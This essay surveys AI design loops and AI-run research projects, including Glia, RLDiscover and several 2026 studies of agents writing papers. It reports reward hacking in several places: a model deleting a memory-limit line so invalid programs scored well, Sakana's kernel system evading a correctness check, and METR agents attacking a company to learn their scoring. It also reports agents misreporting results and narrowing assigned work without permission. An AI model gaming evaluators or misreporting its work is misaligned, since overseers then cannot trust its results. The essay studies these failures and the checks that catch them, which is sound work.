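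Li and colleagues did test finished programs on new tasks. They ran four programs, which RLDiscover had designed for different simulated robots, on eight other tasks each. Three improved on the original algorithm in six or seven of the eight. The fourth improved on it in only two and made performance worse on average. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, constants like Glia's 0.6. A program that transferred well instead used the fraction of training completed, which adapts to runs of any length.

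Hamadanian and colleagues accept that designs will be specialised, and propose running Glia again when conditions change. That is reasonable at about $20 and two hours per search, but someone has to notice the change first. In their experiments a person started each new search, and they leave automatic detection to future work. An operator could at least record the range of prompt and answer lengths on which a router was tested, and set an alert for when live traffic falls outside it.

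### Programs that exploit the score

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues argued that performance problems "naturally admit reliable verifiers", but their longer paper describes several evaluators that accepted programs they should have rejected. One program, mentioned earlier, cut the cost of copying data by leaving some of it out. In the task of spreading a large model's parts over GPUs, a program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the parts a weight of zero, which left hardly anything to balance. The researchers then required at least one copy of every part. In the task about teams of AI agents, some programs skipped a stage of the evaluation and still got high scores.

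The most intricate case comes from the task of placing models on GPUs, where the models on each GPU must fit into its memory:

1. The loop allowed the language model to rewrite the whole program file, including the line that set the memory limit.
2. The model produced a version without that line.
3. When the program tried to check the limit, the missing value caused an error.
4. The program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied.
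5. The evaluator scored the result as if it were valid.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Models often leave out a line by mistake, and most such mistakes break the program or lower its score. A loop that selects by score discards those and keeps the rare mistake that raises it. If each program has a 1 in 100 chance of containing such a flaw, a search of 100 programs has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. If the flaw cuts the measured cost by 90 percent, a correct design is unlikely to beat it.

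Cheng and colleagues found that such exploits were more common and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only a marked section. They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Limited edits protect the constraints outside the marked section, but they rule out any good design that needs changes there.

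Programs that write GPU code have had the same problem. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a GPU. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some results were false, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Later that year Lange and colleagues, also at Sakana, wrote in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that existing kernel benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and tested too narrow a range of conditions.

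The problem persists in newer models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. For example, a model that succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 attempts, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30 has a success rate of 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure and 62.5 percent if those 20 attempts are left out. In August METR reported that agents had attacked a real company during a test, apparently to learn how their work was scored.

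### A case where the true score is known

In most of these examples, someone had to find the cheat by accident or inspection. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which a computer can calculate the true score exactly. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Because the policy is a program with a limited set of inputs, they could work out which facts had determined each decision.

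They then trained the model on a flawed score, which checked whether the facts it cited were enough to justify the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost everything. In one explanation it listed eight facts where three would have been enough. The flawed score ended at 0.940, which on its own would have suggested that training had gone very well, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When they trained the same model on the exact score, the true score rose to 0.871 on average.

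This experiment changed the model itself, whereas a design loop changes only the programs it writes, so the numbers do not apply to design loops. However, the study's method for testing a score in advance could be used there. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote pairs of explanations, knowing which one in each pair was better, and counted how often each score ranked the worse one higher. The flawed score did so in 21 percent of pairs. A score that checked only whether the final decision was right did so in 50 percent, no better than chance. These tests helped predict what kind of failure training would produce, but the amount of damage varied too much between experiments to predict.

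A team could test a router benchmark in the same way before starting a search, by adding deliberate faults to copies of a sound router. One copy might lose one request in 100, and another might read the length of each answer, which a real router would not know. If a faulty copy scores better than the original, the benchmark has a loophole that the agent could exploit.

### What each check can catch

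No single check covers luck, overfitting and reward hacking:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Lucky measurements | Overfitting and most cheats |
| Held-out workloads | Designs that suit or memorise the search traffic | Cheats that work on any traffic |
| Correctness tests | Known faults, such as lost requests | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
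| Tests the agent cannot see or change | Programs written to pass particular tests, and altered scoring code | Mistakes in the hidden tests themselves |
| Limits on which code can change | Deleted constraints | Cheats within the permitted code |
| Search for the worst case | Rare traffic on which a design fails badly | Harm that the chosen measure ignores |
| Reading the winning program | Shortcuts, fixed numbers and rules that never apply | Effects that appear only when the program runs |

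Glia's routing task shows why several checks are necessary. The benchmark simulates 1,000 seconds of traffic, and Hamadanian and colleagues do not say how it treats requests that are unfinished at the end. If it leaves them out of the average, a router could improve its score by holding the slowest requests until the simulation ends. A correctness test that counts finished requests would catch this, but new seeds would not, because the trick works on any traffic.

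The rule against using answer lengths is harder to enforce. The simplest protection is to remove the length from the data that the router receives. But the benchmark's log also lists the answer length of every request, and Glia's Researcher can read the log, so it could write a program that looks up the lengths in a built-in table. That program would score very well on the original workload and fail on a new one, so a held-out workload would expose it. Glia's published router neither reads the length field nor contains such a table, as anyone can confirm by reading its code.

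Tests are hard to keep hidden from an agent that can read and edit its own simulator. The final scoring has to run in a separate copy that the agent cannot access, and the agent must not see the result if the test will be reused.

Average performance can also hide failures on unusual traffic. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi et al., 2025) presents Robusta, which addresses this problem for network algorithms. Hamadanian and colleagues describe it as combining mathematical analysis of existing algorithms with an LLM-driven search for new ones that have better worst-case guarantees. For Glia's router, a search for bad cases might find that a steady stream of short prompts can keep one long prompt waiting indefinitely. The search would have to measure the longest wait, because the mean could still be excellent. It would not show how often such traffic occurs, so the operator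 would still have to decide whether the case matters.

Li and colleagues use software to reload each of RLDiscover's winning programs, confirm that the required parts are present and compare the program with the original. The comparison catches programs whose new code fails and silently falls back to the old version; otherwise, a lucky measurement of the original algorithm could pass for an improvement. The researchers then read every winning program to look for reward hacking, breaches of the test rules and changes to settings that the search was not supposed to touch.

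Reading the generated programs can reveal a search that was too narrow, as well as cheating. When one program showed almost no improvement, Li and colleagues saw that three of its five parts were unchanged from the original and concluded that the search had explored too little. They restarted from a stronger algorithm and gained 27 percent. But reading takes time, and longer programs are harder to read well. In the Berkeley tests, ShinkaEvolve's programs averaged 458 lines, about nine times the length of Glia's router logic.

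## When the agent runs a whole research project

In every task so far, someone decided what counted as a good result before the agent began. For Glia's router, the user supplied everything from the simulator to the target. An agent that runs a whole research project has to supply most of this itself. It must choose a question, decide what measurement would answer it, find a fair comparison and judge when the work is finished.

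Suppose someone asks an agent the general question of whether routers should hold requests back. No program can score the answer. The agent would have to choose several kinds of traffic to test, decide whether the average wait matters more than the longest one, and find the strongest existing routers to compare with. If it chose badly, it would not get a low score that revealed the mistake, and it could end up with a clear answer to a less useful question.

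### What design loops leave to people

Cheng and colleagues divide a typical systems project into five stages:

1. Define the problem.
2. Build a way to test solutions, such as a simulator with recorded workloads.
3. Design a solution.
4. Test it against the baselines, and return to the design if it falls short.
5. Write the paper.

A design loop automates designing and testing. In the group's survey of more than 30 systems researchers, these two stages took about 40 percent of research time. Even if the loop finished both instantly, the other 60 percent would remain, so a project would be at most about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

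Loops seem to make one of the other three stages, building the tests, harder, although Cheng and colleagues write that loops don't change the difficulty of any of them. Engineers comparing three of their own designs can use a benchmark with loopholes, because none of them would submit a router that drops requests. A search through hundreds of programs may well find a loophole, so someone has to close it first, which takes up some of the time the loop saves.

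The Berkeley group expects researchers to move towards choosing problems and setting direction, like advisors to a team of AI assistants. In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees that AI will do best where results are easy to verify, but argues that academic systems research is already short of good problems. Many academics have little contact with the people who use large systems, and deciding where a field should go takes more experience and taste than improving a number. He warns that the result could be "100x more papers and 10x less insight" if loops speed up only the easier part.

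The distributed-systems researcher Murat Demirbas raises a different problem in his review of the group's first paper. He thinks people will struggle to check so many results, and says he would rather supervise two sharp students than 50 mediocre ones. He also suspects that insight often comes from the tedious work that loops take over. Someone who runs the tests by hand may notice, for example, that the test program sends a new request only after an earlier one finishes. A slow system then receives less work, which can make it look better than it is.

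Glia's task with long prompts used this kind of test. The test is reasonable for measuring how much work a cluster can do, but it would hide the queues that form when users keep arriving even when the cluster is busy. The agent was given the test as part of the task and did not have to choose one.

Demirbas bases his objection on his experience as a researcher, not on measurements. If he is right, it applies more strongly to Glia than to score-driven loops. OpenEvolve leaves people to work out why a program is fast, but Glia's agent also does that diagnosis, which is probably the most instructive part of the work.

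Hamadanian and colleagues also acknowledge that designing a new abstraction, such as the interface between two programs, is "qualitatively different" from improving a rule within an existing one. Glia's router, for instance, has to guess how long each answer will be. A new interface could require every request to state an expected length. The merit of that idea depends on whether programmers would give honest estimates, how other software would cope and who would maintain the interface. Engineers can't settle those questions by simulating 1,000 seconds of traffic, and usually rely on argument and a few targeted experiments.

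### Two tests with open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, whose answers it could not look up. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and say what a good follow-up must achieve.

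| | Kirgis and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2, in machine learning | 15, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry |
| Attempts | 2 main runs, and a repeat of one question with another model | 135, with 15 from each of nine agents |
| Grader | Authors of the original papers | GPT-6 Astra, applying conditions that the scientists had reviewed |
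| Result | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections | No paper met every condition |

One question in the smaller study was how to describe and control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has changed in character. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers fixed a software bug, and the agent did all the other engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers.

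The graders found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In the project on changing data, the grader called the agent's reasoning "proof by example" because the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. The study's leaders also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They published the reviews so that others can judge. When they repeated the experiment on the question about changing data, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same problems appeared. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but these failures probably aren't due to a fault in one model or its software.

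To pass the larger study's evaluation, a paper had to meet every condition for honesty, completeness and scientific success. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only one paper was both honest and complete, and it missed some of the success conditions.

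The score of zero out of 135 makes the papers look worse than they are, because 128 lacked an adequate version of some required file or record, which could be as minor as a timestamped plan. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and met at least 90 percent of the success conditions on four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. Still, six of the nine agents never passed the honesty check. The three that did were OpenAI models or Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 5.5, so these failures may be quickly becoming less common.

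Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 hid or misrepresented results, but it failed the honesty check on all 15 papers in the larger study by Lee and colleagues. Different definitions partly explain this, because Lee and colleagues also count careless mismatches between a paper and its code as failures. In the smaller study, the main agent also had instructions to double-check its helper agents, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft.

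### Checking, going back and narrowing the task

Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs. The agent checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them, recognised a shortfall but did not go back to fix it in 34, and reduced the assigned work without permission in 21. They say they drew these runs from 105 papers, which is the output of seven agents, but also that the sample covers all nine. The counts may therefore include few, if any, runs from the two newest agents, which did well on honesty.

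One agent, Claude Fable 5, shows how a check can fail:

1. It planned to test four families of methods at two settings.
2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments but included these families at only one setting.
3. It wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first.
4. The check reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four planned ones had never started.

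The agent trusted this result in its later reviews, and its check repeated the mistake it was supposed to find. A comparison with the original plan would have revealed the gap.

The agents in the smaller study received better criticism but made little use of it. A reviewing model read each draft as a conference referee would, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. By then they had given up their boldest ideas. In the project on personas, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

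Narrowing a claim is honest when the evidence is weak, and the task gave the agent no way to report failure instead of writing a paper. But an agent can respond to criticism by adding a one-sentence caveat rather than running a better experiment, which may take days. In a design loop, a caveat doesn't help because the agent has to improve the system itself, for example by making a router faster.

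Extra time alone doesn't seem to help. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted each agent up to five times until it judged its work complete. Among papers by the same agent, those from longer runs were no better than those from shorter ones.

### Where automated research has worked

The strongest favourable result comes from a project with much clearer goals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in language models. They chose ten kinds, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick. Five agents worked on each for up to 48 hours:

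1. An agent reads a survey of earlier methods and the other agents' results.
2. It proposes a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result.
3. Another model reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
4. The agent uses the method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scores that model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualifies the method if the model's general abilities have clearly declined.

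The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If the original model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the new one scores 0.7, the method has achieved (0.7 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 25 percent, of the possible improvement. The evaluator combines the shares from all the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall.

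For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all tests where an auditing program tried to provoke the behaviour in conversation. The methods reduced the problems but did not remove them. In some runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

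People could check the agents' success because they had defined each behaviour in advance, found several independent ways to measure it and kept one measure out of the agents' reach. Trials were also short, so the agents could test hundreds of ideas. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. People defined the problem and built the tests, and the agents did the rest of the five stages. The experiment is therefore good evidence for large design loops with careful evaluators, but weaker evidence about agents that must choose what to study. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure, since the agents would have nothing to optimise.

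Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method won on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

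The evidence from OpenAI covers a wider range of work but is harder to check. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

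Its agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rates come from an AI classifier and exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published rates are too high if most of those tasks failed.

OpenAI says that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop the work. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but that share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because one sentence from a researcher can end a project that has thousands of lines of code.

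### From a reliable loop to a reliable researcher

Someone who has seen good results from design loops might reason as follows:

1. Agents produce reliable results in design loops.
2. The rest of a research project requires similar skills.
3. People or other models can check the rest of the project about as well as a benchmark checks a design.
4. The mistakes that remain will not add up to much.
5. Agents will therefore produce reliable research.

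Agents are reliable in design loops partly because the benchmark shows which of their attempts is best, as it did for Glia's repeated runs. Four attempts at an open question would also be more likely than one to produce a good paper, but someone would have to recognise it. Picking one of the four at random would be no better than making a single attempt.

The skills an agent uses in a design loop carry over only in part to a whole research project. Opus 4.8 handled the literature search, the code and the GPUs over several days, and its first ideas resembled those of the original authors. It was much worse at deciding whether a small experiment was enough to reject an idea. A design loop rarely tests that skill as severely, because another simulation takes minutes and a person has already chosen the workload. The studies of belief revision discussed earlier also give reason to doubt that agents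 reliably respond to contrary evidence.

It is unclear how well models can check open-ended research. The AI reviewers in the smaller study found many of the same faults as the human graders, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Giving the same reviewers the original authors' papers, with the names removed, would be a simple way to test whether they can recognise good work.

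Small mistakes can add up to a great deal when each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose a project has 20 such steps and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Checking helps only if the agent both detects an error and corrects it. If it detects a share *d* of its errors and corrects a share *c* of those, the error rate per step becomes:

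5% × (1 − *d* × *c*).

| Errors detected | Detected errors corrected | Errors left per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0% | 36% |
| 80% | 90% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 80% | 30% | 3.8% | 46% |
| 20% | 90% | 4.1% | 43% |

The percentages are invented, but the studies contain examples of each kind of checking. Both detection and correction worked when the main agent caught its helpers' false results and kept them out of the paper. The agents that answered valid criticism with caveats resemble the third row, where detection is good but correction is poor. Fable 5's copied list of experiments resembles the last row, because a check that shares the agent's mistake detects very little. Improving detection or correction alone therefore has limited benefit.

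The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the project, but many real errors do little harm. Errors with a common cause tend to occur together, which raises the chance of an error-free run above 36 percent but makes the errors harder for the same agent to detect. The calculation also helps explain the strict grades in the larger study. GPT-6 Astra met 84 percent of the scientists' conditions for the follow-ups. At that rate, a paper that had to meet 20 independent conditions would meet all of them only about 3 percent of the time.

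The timing of a person's checks matters too. The 20-step project takes about 56 steps on average if a reviewer checks only at the end and the agent starts over after any error, but about 26 if the reviewer checks every five steps and the agent repeats only the faulty group. Both figures depend on the reviewer catching every error, and more frequent reviews also take more of the human attention that Demirbas considers scarce. But in both rejected machine-learning projects, the agent gave up its most ambitious goal within the first ten hours. A researcher checking in at that point could have questioned the decision with most of the six days left.
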